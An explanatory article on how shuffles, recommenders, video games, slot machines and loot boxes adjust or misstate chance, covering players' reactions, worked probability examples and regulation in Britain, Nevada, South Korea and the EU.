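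$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64}$$

It comes last unless all three orders put it somewhere else, so its chance of coming last is 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64.

| Position of the song just played | Fair shuffle | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 1.6% |
| Second | 25% | 10.9% |
| Third | 25% | 29.7% |
| Last | 25% | 57.8% |

The total variation distance between the two columns is 0.375, so the listener hears something far from a fair shuffle. In this small example, drawing 100 orders would put the song last almost every time.

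The effect is weaker when many songs are involved. For the listener who plays 20 songs a day from a list of 50, suppose the software simply keeps the order with the fewest of yesterday's songs among the first 20. Choosing from 100 orders reduces the average number of repeats from eight to about four. Choosing from 300 reduces it only to about three, because orders with almost no repeats are so rare. Spotify's real score is more complicated, but drawing more orders will bring diminishing gains there too.

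If a listener hears the songs only through this playlist, Fewer Repeats should give each one about the same share of plays in the long run, because a song's score depends only on how recently that song played. It spreads the plays more evenly over time. Likewise, selection left heads at 50% in the earlier pairs of coin tosses but made the outcome change more often.

Spotify acknowledges that the new mode is less random, telling customers who are thinking of switching back that "More randomness in your playlist can mean hearing the same tracks more often." Paying customers can still choose the Standard mode in the playback settings. This mode gives every song a random number and sorts the songs by those numbers, which makes every order equally likely, as Fisher-Yates does. Few people are likely to choose it, since most never change a default. Popular Science cites a Microsoft study in which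 95% of users kept every default setting.

### When the listener is right

Complaints about shuffle can come from real faults as well as from misunderstanding chance. *Is Spotify's shuffle actually random?* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that a Reddit user with a playlist of 2,000 songs had begun to predict what would play next. The user downloaded their listening history and found the same 72 songs in the same order on two consecutive days, with Fewer Repeats switched on. The chance that two fair shuffles of 2,000 songs share such a run anywhere is less than 1 in 10²³⁰. Siddiqui suggests that Spotify may have stored the old queue or reused a seed, either of which would reproduce the same order. This is one user's account, but if it is accurate, the shuffle was broken. Companies that attribute every complaint to users' intuitions about chance will miss faults like this.

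Other listeners say they want randomness but describe something else. In *Ruffle*, Presti, Avanzini and colleagues (2021) asked 84 Italian listeners how a shuffle should work. Seven wrote that it should be as random as possible, with no distinctions between songs. But when asked about particular features, almost all of the seven wanted the artist and album to vary and the genre to stay the same. Only four of the 84 were indifferent to all six features in the questionnaire, the answer that fits a fair shuffle. Presti and colleagues take this as a sign that people understand randomness poorly, but people may equally be using "random" loosely to mean varied.

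The 84 listeners gave 49 different combinations of answers, so no single shuffle would suit them all. Presti and colleagues therefore built one with a slider for each feature, such as the artist. After each song, their software adjusts each remaining song's chance of playing next according to how similar it is to the one that just played. With the artist slider at 0.5, the artist makes no difference. At 0.25, a song by a different artist is three times as likely to come next as one by the same artist. In the playlist of 20 songs by five artists, this cuts the chance that the second song is by the same artist as the first from about 16% to 6%. One drawback is that songs that fit the settings badly pile up at the end of the playlist. Of 23 people who tried the shuffle, 19 liked it and 22 said they would use it, but the researchers did not compare it blind with an ordinary shuffle.

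### Variety without chance

A shuffle reorders songs that the listener has already chosen. A recommender picks the items, usually by predicting how much a person will like each one and showing the highest-scoring items first. The top ten may then be nearly identical, as when someone who liked one crime series gets ten more. Recommenders can add variety in several ways, most of which don't bend chance because they involve no random draw.

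One of the oldest is maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed for search results. It builds the list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item *d* with the highest value of

$$\lambda \, \text{Rel}(d) - (1-\lambda) \max_{s \in S} \text{Sim}(d, s)$$

Here Rel(*d*) is the item's predicted relevance, *S* is the set of items already on the list, and Sim(*d*, *s*) is the similarity between *d* and one of those items. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts compared with variety.

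Suppose three films have relevance scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6. The first two are heist films, with a similarity of 0.9, and the third is a documentary, with a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Let λ be 0.7. The list starts with the most relevant film. The other heist film then scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325, while the documentary scores 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39, so the documentary comes second. If λ were above about 0.76, the other heist film would come second instead. The same scores and λ always produce the same list.

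Calibration instead matches the list to the mix of things a person usually chooses. If someone spends 80% of their listening time on music and 20% on podcasts, a calibrated list of ten would have eight music items and two podcasts. A recommender that picks the most likely type for each slot would show ten music items. One that filled each slot at random, with an 80% chance of music, would leave out podcasts about 11% of the time. A calibrated list always has the right proportions, which is what people wrongly expect of a small random sample.

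The right mix can also depend on the situation. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Spotify's Home page that learns how each user's preferred mix of music, podcasts and audiobooks varies with the time of day, day of the week and device. The system increased engagement with the page, particularly with podcasts, which Spotify's older data underrepresented.

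### Chance as a way to learn

Recommenders use real chance when they explore. A system that shows people only what it predicts they will like collects no data on whether they would like something else. Software that balances these two aims is called a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines must also choose between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Zhao and Schultzberg explain in *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* that bandits gradually move users from options that perform badly to those that perform well. Contextual bandits, like the one on Spotify's Home page, also use information about the user and the situation.

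In the simplest kind of bandit, the software shows the current favourite most of the time and otherwise picks at random. If it picks at random 10% of the time from five songs, including the favourite, the favourite appears 92% of the time and each of the others 2%. This randomness lets the company compare songs fairly, because the people who see each of the less favoured songs are a random sample of users.

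Adjusting the random picks that a recommender uses to test songs can bias the results in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose the software redraws whenever it picks a song that the listener has heard recently. The picks may feel fresher, but the software will now test each song mainly on people who don't often play it. A song with devoted fans will look less popular than it is, because the test leaves out many of those fans. The company could correct for this if it recorded the true probability of every choice after the redraw, but not if it assumed that the original odds still applied.

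### Do people like the added variety?

People tend to rate lists of near-identical items poorly. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of research on calibration, describes a preliminary study of a shopping app in which users thought recommendations based only on similarity were significantly worse than diversified or calibrated ones. But in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a study of product recommendations, people found the more diverse suggestions less relevant. Substitutes for a product and items that go with it best combined diversity and relevance.

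*Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a larger test, a ten-day experiment with about 400,000 users. A determinantal point process is a probability model that favours sets of items that are good and unlike each other. For instance, if all items are equally good, a pair with a similarity of 0.1 is about five times as probable as a pair with a similarity of 0.9. The two versions tested raised the service's measure of diversity by 12% and 15%, but reduced relevance.

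A list that is more varied by calculation may not seem more varied to the person using it. *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026) therefore measures the two separately, using a questionnaire about how diverse the recommendations felt and a calculation of how diverse the users' actual choices were. Calculated measures of diversity can also disagree with each other. In *FedFlex* (2025), a small live study of Netflix recommendations, researchers applied maximal marginal relevance to the lists from two recommenders. This brought new genres into both sets of lists, but the share of the catalogue that the recommendations covered rose for one recommender and fell for the other. Participants were also unsure whether the recommendations were personalised at all.

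In a 53-day field study, *Beyond Centralization* (2026), users could turn on a mode with more diverse recommendations. They clicked on 62.07% of recommendations in that mode and 65.37% in the standard one, and the rate for the diverse mode fell slightly over time. The researchers concluded that variety works best as an option that users control, as Apple's Smart Shuffle had been. The difference in clicks is small, though, and clicks are an incomplete measure of what people want, since someone may click on another crime series and still be glad that the list included something else.

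## Why do video games misstate the odds?

Strategy games often show players the probability of an outcome, which music players and recommenders rarely do. Players complain when the results don't seem to fit those probabilities. Sid Meier, who created the Civilization series, described such complaints in his keynote at the 2010 Game Developers Conference, *The Psychology of Game Design (Everything You Know Is Wrong)*.

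Meier's studio, Firaxis, had been testing Civilization Revolution, a game in which chance helps decide battles. In an example from Meier reported by Vator, an attacker with a strength of 1.5 fights barbarians with a strength of 0.5, which gives the attacker 3-to-1 odds, or a 75% chance of winning. Testers saw the two strengths before the battle and expected to win every time. When they lost, as they should have about a quarter of the time, they thought something was wrong.

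The testers reacted differently when the odds favoured the enemy. *AVC at GDC '10, Day Four* (Teti, 2010) reports that those who won a battle at 1-to-3 odds did not object, and credited their own "brilliant strategy and tactics". If they had simply believed that the stronger side always wins, these victories should have seemed as wrong as the defeats. VentureBeat quotes Meier as saying, "Something is going on there. But it's not mathematics." The testers wanted to win, and teaching them probability would not have changed that.

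Firaxis instead changed the game by adding more dice rolls to each battle, which makes the stronger side win more often. If the stronger side has a 75% chance of winning a single round, it will win a best-of-three battle 84% of the time and a best-of-five battle 90% of the time.

Testers accepted an occasional loss at 2-to-1 odds, but not two in a row. The chance of losing two such battles in a row is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, and a player who fights ten has a 58% chance of it happening at some point. Firaxis made the game take earlier battles into account. Teti points out that this built the gambler's fallacy into the code, because a win became more likely after a loss.

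Testers also refused to accept losing with a strength of 20 against 10, which the game treated the same as 2 against 1. They may have been right, because a bigger battle is more predictable if it consists of many small fights. A side that wins each fight two thirds of the time will win most of three fights 74% of the time, but most of 29 fights about 97% of the time. Firaxis raised the stronger side's odds for 20 against 10.

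Teti says the game stayed about as hard as before. The screen showed strengths, not percentages, so the changes didn't put a false percentage on it, but a player who worked out the odds from those strengths would now get the wrong answer. Other games show a percentage and then use a different one.

### Averaging two numbers

In Fire Emblem, where characters who die in battle usually stay dead, players see the percentage chance that an attack will hit. The early games drew a random whole number from 0 to 99, and the attack hit if the number was lower than the displayed percentage. *Victory Probability in the Fire Emblem Arena* (Brockmann, 2018) explains that most later games draw two such numbers and compare their average with the displayed percentage. Averages tend to fall near the middle of the range, so attacks with a high displayed chance hit more often than shown, and those with a low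 one hit less often.

The actual odds follow from counting pairs. Two numbers from 0 to 99 can come up in 100 × 100 = 10,000 equally likely ways. With a displayed rate of 90%, the attack misses if the two numbers add up to 180 or more. The highest possible total is 198, which only one pair gives (99 and 99). Two pairs give 197, three give 196, and so on down to 180, which 19 pairs give. The number of pairs that miss is therefore

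$$1 + 2 + \dots + 19 = 190$$

The other 9,810 pairs hit, so the actual chance is 98.10%.

With a displayed rate of 30%, the attack hits if the two numbers add up to 59 or less. One pair gives a total of 0, two give 1, and so on up to 59, which 60 pairs give. The number of pairs that hit is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 60 = 1{,}830$$

so the actual chance is 18.30%.

Three of the more recent games use a different formula, which leaves rates below 50% unchanged and raises the higher ones slightly less. Fire Emblem Wiki's *True hit* lists the actual rates for both methods.

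| Displayed chance to hit | Average of two numbers | Newer formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.30% | 30% |
| 50% | 50.50% | 50% |
| 70% | 82.30% | 78.87% |
| 90% | 98.10% | 97.05% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.82% |

Averaging applies to both sides. An enemy with a displayed 30% chance of hitting the player's character hits less often than that, but so does the player when attacking at low odds. Each attack is still independent of the one before, so two misses in a row at a displayed 90% are rarer only because each miss is rarer. They happen about once in 2,800 pairs of attacks instead of once in 100.

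### Help after a miss

In XCOM, another Firaxis series, squads of soldiers fight aliens, and a missed shot can get a soldier permanently killed. Its lead designer, Jake Solomon, told the podcast Designer Notes (2024) that players treat a 75% chance to hit as nearly certain. In the 2012 remake, XCOM: Enemy Unknown, he therefore made the actual chance on normal difficulty about 1.2 times the displayed one, so a displayed 75% was really about 90%. By his recollection, missing a shot with a displayed chance of at least 50% also added 15 percentage points to the next soldier's chance. The game never told players about either rule. On higher difficulty levels, the displayed odds were the actual odds.

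Mirado's *XCOM 2 Is (Un)Fair* gives the corresponding rules for the sequel, taken from the game's files. On Rookie, the easiest setting, the game multiplies the player's chance to hit by 1.2 and adds 10 percentage points for each miss in a row. On Veteran, it multiplies the chance by 1.1 and adds 10 points per miss. On Commander, it adds 15 points per miss but has no multiplier. The bonuses for misses apply only to shots above 50%, and none of this help can raise a chance above 95%. Legend, the hardest setting, uses the displayed odds. For a shot with a displayed chance of 70%, the rules give the following chances.

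| Setting | First shot | After one miss | After two misses | Chance of three misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rookie | 84% | 94% | 95% | 0.05% |
| Veteran | 77% | 87% | 95% | 0.15% |
| Commander | 70% | 85% | 95% | 0.2% |
| Legend | 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.7% |

These figures fit Solomon's statement, in *Jake Solomon explains the careful use of randomness in XCOM 2*, that a displayed 85% is often closer to 95% on the lower difficulty settings. Anand Gupta, lead designer of an expansion to the first game, told PCGamesN that on Easy a player who has missed three times in a row cannot miss the fourth shot, even at a displayed 1%, but Solomon was fairly sure that shots below 50% got no bonus.

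The superhero comedy Dispatch, in which players send heroes out on jobs, follows XCOM's example. It has had more than five million players, according to its developer, AdHoc Studio. The studio's founders, Nick Herman and Dennis Lenart, explained the game's rules at the Game Developers Conference in March 2026, in *Turning a "Dead" Genre into a Breakout Hit*. The first three jobs with a displayed chance above 76% succeeded automatically. After that, such jobs used the true odds until one failed, and then the next three succeeded automatically again. The game also raised any chance between 1% and 14% to 15%.

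Suppose a player attempts only jobs with a displayed chance of 80%. The first three succeed automatically, as do the three after each failure. The true odds then apply, and the next failure takes five more attempts on average. The player therefore fails about one job in eight, a success rate of 87.5%, and never fails twice in a row.

The rules also make some differences between displayed odds meaningless. A player who swaps heroes to raise a job's displayed odds from 2% to 14% gains nothing, since both become 15%. Displayed odds of 77% and 99% also give the same result while the automatic successes last.

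Testers said Dispatch felt fair, "if a bit easy at times", according to PC Gamer's *Just like XCOM, superhero comedy Dispatch cheats random percentages of success*. For the final episode, in which everything goes wrong at once, AdHoc switched off all the hidden help. Lenart said this made the game feel much harder, as the studio wanted.

### Fewer streaks at the same average

The rules in XCOM and Dispatch break up runs of bad luck, but they also raise the average rate of success. A designer can break up such runs without raising the average.

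Long runs of failure happen even when a game follows its stated odds. *A New Algorithm for Controlled Randomness* (Skarupke, 2019) gives two examples, a 50% item drop that fails ten times in a row and a 90% attack that misses three times in a row. The chances are 1 in 1,024 and 1 in 1,000. If five million players each make three such attacks, about 5,000 will miss all three, and some will conclude that the game is broken.

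Warcraft III and Dota 2 deal with this using a method that players call pseudo-random distribution, which is unrelated to pseudorandom number generators. Dota 2 Wiki's *Pseudo random distribution* describes a weapon with a stated 25% chance of stunning its target. The actual chance is about 8.5% on the first hit, rises by about 8.5 percentage points after each failure, and returns to 8.5% after a success.

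The starting chance, *C*, has to be low enough to keep the average at one success in four hits. The first hit after a success always takes place. A second is needed if the first fails, which has a probability of 1 − *C*. A third is needed if the second fails too, and so on. The average number of hits per success is the sum of these probabilities:

$$1 + (1-C) + (1-C)(1-2C) + (1-C)(1-2C)(1-3C) + \dots = 4$$

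This gives a *C* of about 8.47%. The table compares the method with independent hits that each have a 25% chance.

| Hits since the last stun | Chance on this hit | Still no stun after this hit | The same with independent hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 56.7% | 42.2% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 21.6% | 23.7% |
| 8 | 67.8% | 1.4% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 0.05% | 5.6% |
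| 12 | 100% | 0% | 3.2% |

Long waits between stuns almost disappear, and so do clusters of stuns. The chance that a hit stuns right after another stun is 8.5% instead of 25%. The stated 25% is an average, and almost no individual hit has exactly that chance. If the count of hits since the last stun carries over between targets, a player who tracks it can use the early hits, which are unlikely to stun, on a weak enemy and save the later ones for a strong enemy.

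Keeping the average right requires care. Diplograph's *The Dota 2 Pseudo-Random Distribution Creates Semi-Consistent Effects* notes that Warcraft III, where the method originated, has incorrect values of *C* for higher rates.

The average also goes up if the designer increases the chance after each failure without lowering it at the start. Shacknews' *Sid Meier and Rob Pardo on Probability and Player Psychology* reports that Pardo, a designer of World of Warcraft, described a rule for items that players must collect from defeated enemies. The chance rises with each kill, up to 100%, and resets when the item drops. If it started at 25% and rose by 25 points each time, players would need about 2.2 kills per item on average, compared with four at a constant 25%.

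Soren Johnson, who worked on Civilization IV, suggests a more transparent method in Game Developer's *GD Column 9* (2009). Software can deal dice rolls from a shuffled "deck of dice". Two dice can land in 36 ways, so a deck with one card for each would give a total of seven exactly six times in every 36 rolls. Players who know about the deck can plan around what is left in it.

Sometimes players have good reason to dislike clusters. Civilization III scattered iron at random, so a large continent could end up with a single cluster that one opponent controlled. Players without iron could not build certain units. Civilization IV kept iron deposits at least seven tiles apart, much as Spotify once spaced out an artist's songs.

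### What false odds teach

Many players object to hidden help. In the forum thread *LYING TO PLAYERS*, a critic of Fire Emblem's averaging proposes showing the actual rate, showing a range, or reworking the combat so the numbers don't need adjusting. In the thread *Question about character losses and added difficulty*, a player wants the game to show on screen any help it gives on easier settings.

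False odds can lead players who calculate correctly to make the wrong choice. Suppose a Fire Emblem player needs one hit to defeat an enemy, and can either attack once at a displayed 50% or twice at a displayed 35%. Two attacks look better, because the displayed odds imply a 1 − 0.65², or about 58%, chance that at least one hits. But each of those attacks actually has only a 24.85% chance of hitting, so the chance that at least one hits is 43.5%, compared with 50.5% for the single attack.

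Players who don't calculate may learn the wrong odds from experience. Someone who plays XCOM 2 on Rookie sees shots with a displayed 85% chance miss about one time in 20. On Legend, shots with the same displayed chance miss three times as often. The finale of Dispatch makes a similar switch after a season in which high percentages have seldom failed. Farmer and colleagues found that people can learn that runs are common by watching long series of coin flips, so players can presumably also learn from a game that an 85% chance almost never fails. Accurate odds will then look rigged to them, which will give designers more reason to adjust the odds.

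Meier says games misstate the odds because "gameplay is a psychological experience". According to Game Developer, he found that players take credit for their successes, blame the game for their failures, and suspect the computer of choosing random numbers to make things difficult. A player who thinks the game is cheating may stop playing. Meier also described an "unholy alliance" in which player and designer both pretend certain things so they can have fun together.

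This is a good reason to let players win more often, but a weaker one for showing them the wrong number. XCOM could multiply the chance to hit by 1.2 and display the result. The best argument for hiding the increase is that it makes misses easier to accept. A player who misses at a displayed 75% has less reason to feel cheated than one who misses at a displayed 90%, even if the actual chance was 90% both times. In the Civilization forum thread *The AI CHEATS! (Admitted to by Sid) lol*, one player suggested showing 90% for a battle that the player has a 99% chance of winning. However, this works only while players believe the displayed number and are therefore misled.

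Hidden help may also undermine part of what players enjoy. Solomon told Designer Notes that winning in XCOM feels good because players have succeeded against "real odds, not fake video game odds", but many players on normal difficulty had won with hidden help. The help didn't stop complaints either. According to PC Gamer, some players who missed a 95% shot accused Solomon of tampering with the odds to hurt them, when he had tilted the odds in their favour.

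There is little experimental evidence on any of this. *Probability in Video Games*, a research proposal, aimed to reproduce Meier's observations. Players would see their chances in words, as percentages or frequencies, and possibly as graphics, and the study would measure their regret and disappointment. The proposal suggested testing skewed odds later, but it reports no results. Designers' accounts of their own testing are useful evidence that players dislike losing at good odds, but they don't show that players prefer hidden help to the same help displayed openly.

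Accurate odds have worked well in at least one game. Johnson writes that showing the exact chance of winning each battle in Civilization IV "drastically increased player satisfaction". Years later, he told Solomon that players still had some trouble with the percentages, but that losing a battle was rarely a disaster because they could build more units. In XCOM, by contrast, one miss can get a soldier killed whom the player has spent hours training.

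Knowing how the odds work doesn't necessarily make such a miss less painful. Solomon told Rock Paper Shotgun that when he went back to XCOM as a player, he was "unbelievably frustrated" by missed shots. In his next game, Midnight Suns, he dropped hit percentages. Chance decides which cards players draw, but players can see what each attack will do before they choose it.

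## Where do rules require real chance?

Regulators often forbid hidden help like XCOM's when people bet money on the outcome. Companies licensed to offer online gambling in Britain must follow the Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021). Requirement 7A, in the section on random outcomes (*RTS 7*), states that results must be "acceptably random" and that games must not be compensated. A compensated game changes the chance of winning according to earlier payouts or takings. For example, a slot game would be compensated if it became more likely to pay out after a long losing run, or less likely to pay out after a jackpot.

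Other requirements rule out subtler ways of bending chance. A game must use random numbers in the order it receives them and may not discard any to suit earlier results, which prevents best-of-k selection. A virtual coin must have a 0.5 probability of landing heads on every toss. Companies must also tell customers about their chances before they bet, such as the probability of each win or the average share of stakes the game returns.

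### Testing for chance

Results are acceptably random if statistical analysis can demonstrate it "to a high degree of confidence". A simple test compares how often each result came up with how often it should have:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Here *O*ᵢ is the number of times result *i* came up and *E*ᵢ is the expected number. Suppose that in 6,000 rolls of a virtual die, six comes up 1,100 times and every other number 980 times. The expected count for each number is 1,000, so the total is 10 + 5 × 0.4 = 12. A fair die scores 12 or more about 3.5% of the time, so this result is suspicious but not conclusive. The same proportions in 60,000 rolls would give a score of 120, which a fair die would practically never reach.

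This test ignores the order of the results, so a compensated game can pass it. Dota 2's rising chance of a stun still averages 25%, but both hits stun in only about 2.1% of consecutive pairs, compared with 6.25% when hits are independent. A tester therefore also has to count pairs and runs.

The Commission also expects that nobody can feasibly predict the next number without fully knowing the algorithm and seed. Statistical tests alone cannot establish this, because a predictable generator can pass them.

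Even a good generator can give unfair results if the software converts its numbers carelessly. For example, a generator might produce whole numbers from 1 to 100,000 for a game that needs one of 52 cards. Since 100,000 isn't divisible by 52, assigning the numbers to the cards in turn gives four cards 1,924 numbers each and the rest 1,923. That bias is tiny, but it would be much larger if the generator produced only numbers from 1 to 100. The Commission requires the conversion to preserve the generator's uniformity and, in some circumstances, requires independent third-party testing.

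### Why losing gamblers get no help

Suppose a £1 bet pays £3.80 with a constant 25% chance, so it returns 95p on average. If the operator used Dota 2's method instead, the long-run average would stay the same, but the value of each bet would depend on earlier results.

| Bets since the last win, including this one | Chance of winning | Average return on £1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | £0.32 |
| 3 | 25.4% | £0.97 |
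| 5 | 42.4% | £1.61 |
| 8 | 67.8% | £2.58 |

On a shared machine, someone who knew the method could watch others lose the first three bets and then start betting, since from the fourth bet the average return exceeds the stake. The earlier players would in effect be paying for those winnings. Giving each customer a separate count would prevent this, but it would make the belief behind the gambler's fallacy true, because customers who had lost several times would have a real reason to keep betting.

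An operator could publish the method, and customers could then plan around it. The Commission does allow some games to change during play. Bonus rounds can have different rules if random events trigger them, and the Commission's guidance mentions games in which players collect tokens to qualify for a bonus round. Nevada has a similar ban on compensation. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) forbids gambling machines to alter any function according to the share of bets they have actually kept.

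### Near misses on slot machines

A near miss is a loss that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. Chance alone produces some near misses, but *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) explains how a machine can show more. Three mechanical reels with 22 stops each have 22³ = 10,648 combinations, so the rarest possible jackpot comes up once in 10,648 plays on average. In 1984 Inge Telnaes patented a way around this limit. A computer picks the result from longer "virtual" reels, and the physical reels only display it. The patent describes a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

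In one game, a high-paying double 7 has 2 of the 22 stops on the first physical reel but only 2 of the 64 on the virtual one. If all three reels were like this, someone who counted the symbols would expect three double 7s once in 1,331 plays, but they would actually come up once in 32,768.

Manufacturers can also give extra virtual stops to the blanks on either side of a jackpot symbol, a technique called clustering. On one 72-stop virtual reel, the top symbol has one stop, but the blanks directly above and below it have five each. In 72 spins, the symbol lands on average once on the payline, the row that decides the result, and ten times directly above or below it. On an ordinary mechanical reel, it would land directly above or below the payline only twice for each time it landed on the payline.

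Nevada approved virtual reels in 1983. At the hearing, a lawyer for the manufacturer IGT said that showing jackpot symbols too often beside the payline would be "false advertising", and added that IGT would want to do it too if the state allowed it.

Another manufacturer, Universal, put extra near misses on the payline itself. Its machines first determined whether the player had won. After a loss, they selected a losing combination to display, often one with jackpot symbols. The Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says* reports that in 1989 the Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 to make Universal alter the machines, which made up nearly 10% of the state's 122,000. Universal's machines paid out no more often than others.

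Ed Allen, an official at the state's Gaming Control Board, told the commission that players should be able to estimate their odds by counting symbols on the payline. If a 7 lands on each of three independent reels once in 20 spins, three 7s will come up once in 8,000 spins. If the machine swaps its losing displays so that each reel shows a 7 once in eight spins, the odds appear to be 1 in 512, but the jackpot still comes up only once in 8,000 spins.

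Universal's lawyer objected that its competitors also produced near misses, above and below the payline. Harrigan (2008) notes in *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics* that the ruling did not ban those. One reason to treat them differently is that a careful player can still work out the odds from the payline, despite the clustering. But few players keep count, and the rest see jackpot symbols just miss the payline far more often than they would by chance. The British standards also ban replacing one losing result with another that looks closer to a win.

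### Do near misses keep people playing?

In 1953, the psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play again, and that "this reinforcement costs the owner of the device nothing", in a passage quoted in the review *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) reviewed the experiments since then in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* and found the evidence inconsistent.

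In one of the most cited near-miss studies, Kassinove and Schare had people play a simulated slot machine that showed near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of plays. The machine then stopped producing wins or near misses, and the researchers counted how many more times people played. The averages were 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7, respectively. Pisklak and colleagues suspect that a few very persistent players raised the middle figure. They also find it puzzling that near misses would affect how long people played in a test that no longer contained any.

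Another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues, began with 48 plays that included nine wins and 12 near misses. Wins then stopped, and people who still saw near misses played longer than people who didn't. But every win in the first stage came right after a near miss. A near miss therefore meant a 75% chance of winning on the next play, so people had good reason to continue, unlike on a real slot machine, where a near miss doesn't predict a win.

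Ghezzi and colleagues tried to reproduce the earlier findings in three experiments. The rate of near misses affected how long people played in only one of them, and the most effective rate was 66%. A study of 36 people at electronic roulette terminals in a real casino found no effect on time spent or number of bets.

In their own test, Pisklak and colleagues analysed 178 students who had chosen to play more than 300 rounds at five cents each, with a one in five chance of winning 40 cents. After round 300, the wins stopped, and students instead saw either near misses or losses that looked less like wins. Students who saw the near misses did not play significantly longer, and two experiments with eight pigeons each were also inconclusive.

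These results are weak evidence that near misses have no effect. The student data favoured no effect by only about 2.4 to 1. The students had also learned on a game that paid back an average of eight cents per five-cent bet, far more than a slot machine does. In a further experiment, pigeons did not keep responding longer for a signal they had clearly learned to associate with food, so counting plays after the wins stop may be a poor way to detect this kind of effect. That possibility also casts doubt on the positive findings.

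Other researchers treat the effect as established. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* and *Autonomic responses during Gambling* both state that near misses on around 30% of plays prolong gambling. The second cites work by MacLin and colleagues. But Pisklak and colleagues report that players in that experiment continued longest at 45%, and that the differences were not significant. The claim that near misses frustrate people but still make them want to play on has more support.

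Universal's machines gave players a false idea of the odds, so Nevada's objection holds even if the machines didn't lead anyone to play longer.

### Paying for a random item

Many video games sell random items, often called loot boxes. A player pays for a chance at a rare character or weapon, and some games guarantee one after a set number of failures. Suppose each draw costs $2 and has a 1% chance of success, and the 100th draw is certain to succeed if the first 99 have failed. Players make each draw only if all the earlier ones failed, so the average number of draws is

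$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{99} = \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{0.01} \approx 63.4$$

The guarantee lowers the average cost from $200 to about $127. But a company can offer a guarantee and still keep the average cost at $200 by lowering the chance on the other draws.

| Rule | Average cost | Highest possible cost | Share of players who pay the highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance, no guarantee | $200 | No limit | – |
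| 1% chance, certain on the 100th draw | $127 | $200 | 37% |
| 0.8% chance, certain on the 200th draw | $200 | $400 | 20% |

A guarantee protects players from the worst luck, but it also gives them a reason to keep paying. Under the second rule, someone who has failed 90 times is right to think a win is due, because they need fewer than ten more draws on average, at a cost of about $19. Players can't work this out from the 1% chance alone, so they need to know the terms of the guarantee as well as the odds.

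South Korea has required companies to publish the odds of paid random items since March 2024. *게임위, 확률형 아이템 표시의무 위반 해외 게임 적발* (문, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the country's game regulator had warned players about a foreign game that did not comply. The authorities planned to restrict the game's distribution if its publisher ignored an order to correct this.

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Cognosphere, the company behind Genshin Impact. The FTC had accused it of misleading players, including children, about the odds and real cost of rare prizes. Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million and to disclose its loot box odds and the exchange rates between its in-game currencies. It also agreed not to sell loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent.

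### The MapleStory odds

The online game MapleStory sells Cubes, which randomly change the bonuses on a character's equipment. In January 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined the game's publisher, Nexon, 11.642 billion won. According to Inven Global's *Nexon’s MapleStory Appeals Fine as Seoul High Court Resumes Hearing in April*, the commission found that Nexon had changed the odds so that popular bonuses would not appear, and had not told players.

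Players could hardly have discovered this from their own results. If a bonus has a 1% chance, about 5% of people who try 300 times won't get it, so even 300 failures in a row would not prove that the company had removed it.

Nexon went to court to overturn the fine, arguing that it had no legal duty to publish odds before March 2024 and that the KFTC is applying the new law to old conduct. Asia Business Daily's *Nexon Claims "Retroactive Regulation" vs. KFTC Asserts "Consumer Deception"* reports that Nexon also called it inconsistent to treat silence about a change as deception while accepting silence about the original odds. But players who had bought Cubes before the change had some idea of what to expect, and Nexon's silence let them keep relying on it. The KFTC says that hiding an unfavourable change was already illegal under consumer law. It cited internal Nexon documents about the need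 to conceal the change, and put sales of Cubes at 537 billion won.

In November 2024 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Nexon to give one player a partial refund. According to NewsTomato's *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 116억 과징금 선고 9월로 연기* (2026), the court accepted that Nexon's failure to disclose the change was deceptive. But that case was about cancelling a contract under civil law, while the fine rests on electronic commerce law. Lee Cheol-woo, a lawyer who worked on the Supreme Court case, thought the judges reviewing the fine were more likely to reconsider its size than to cancel it.

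The Seoul High Court was due to rule on the fine on 22 July 2026, but postponed its verdict to 2 September and then reopened the arguments. The court had still not ruled by 27 October, when 정 (2026) reported in *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 소송 장기화···28일 다시 법정으로* that the next hearing would be the following day.

### European rules

Cheon (2026), in *EU Tightens Loot Box Rules… Korean Developers Face Risk*, reported in October that the European Union was pursuing new legislation on loot boxes and other game features that encourage spending.

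Two broader EU laws already apply to some systems that adjust chance. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An adjusted playlist is unlikely to do that much harm, but an AI system that misled people about their odds to keep them gambling might.

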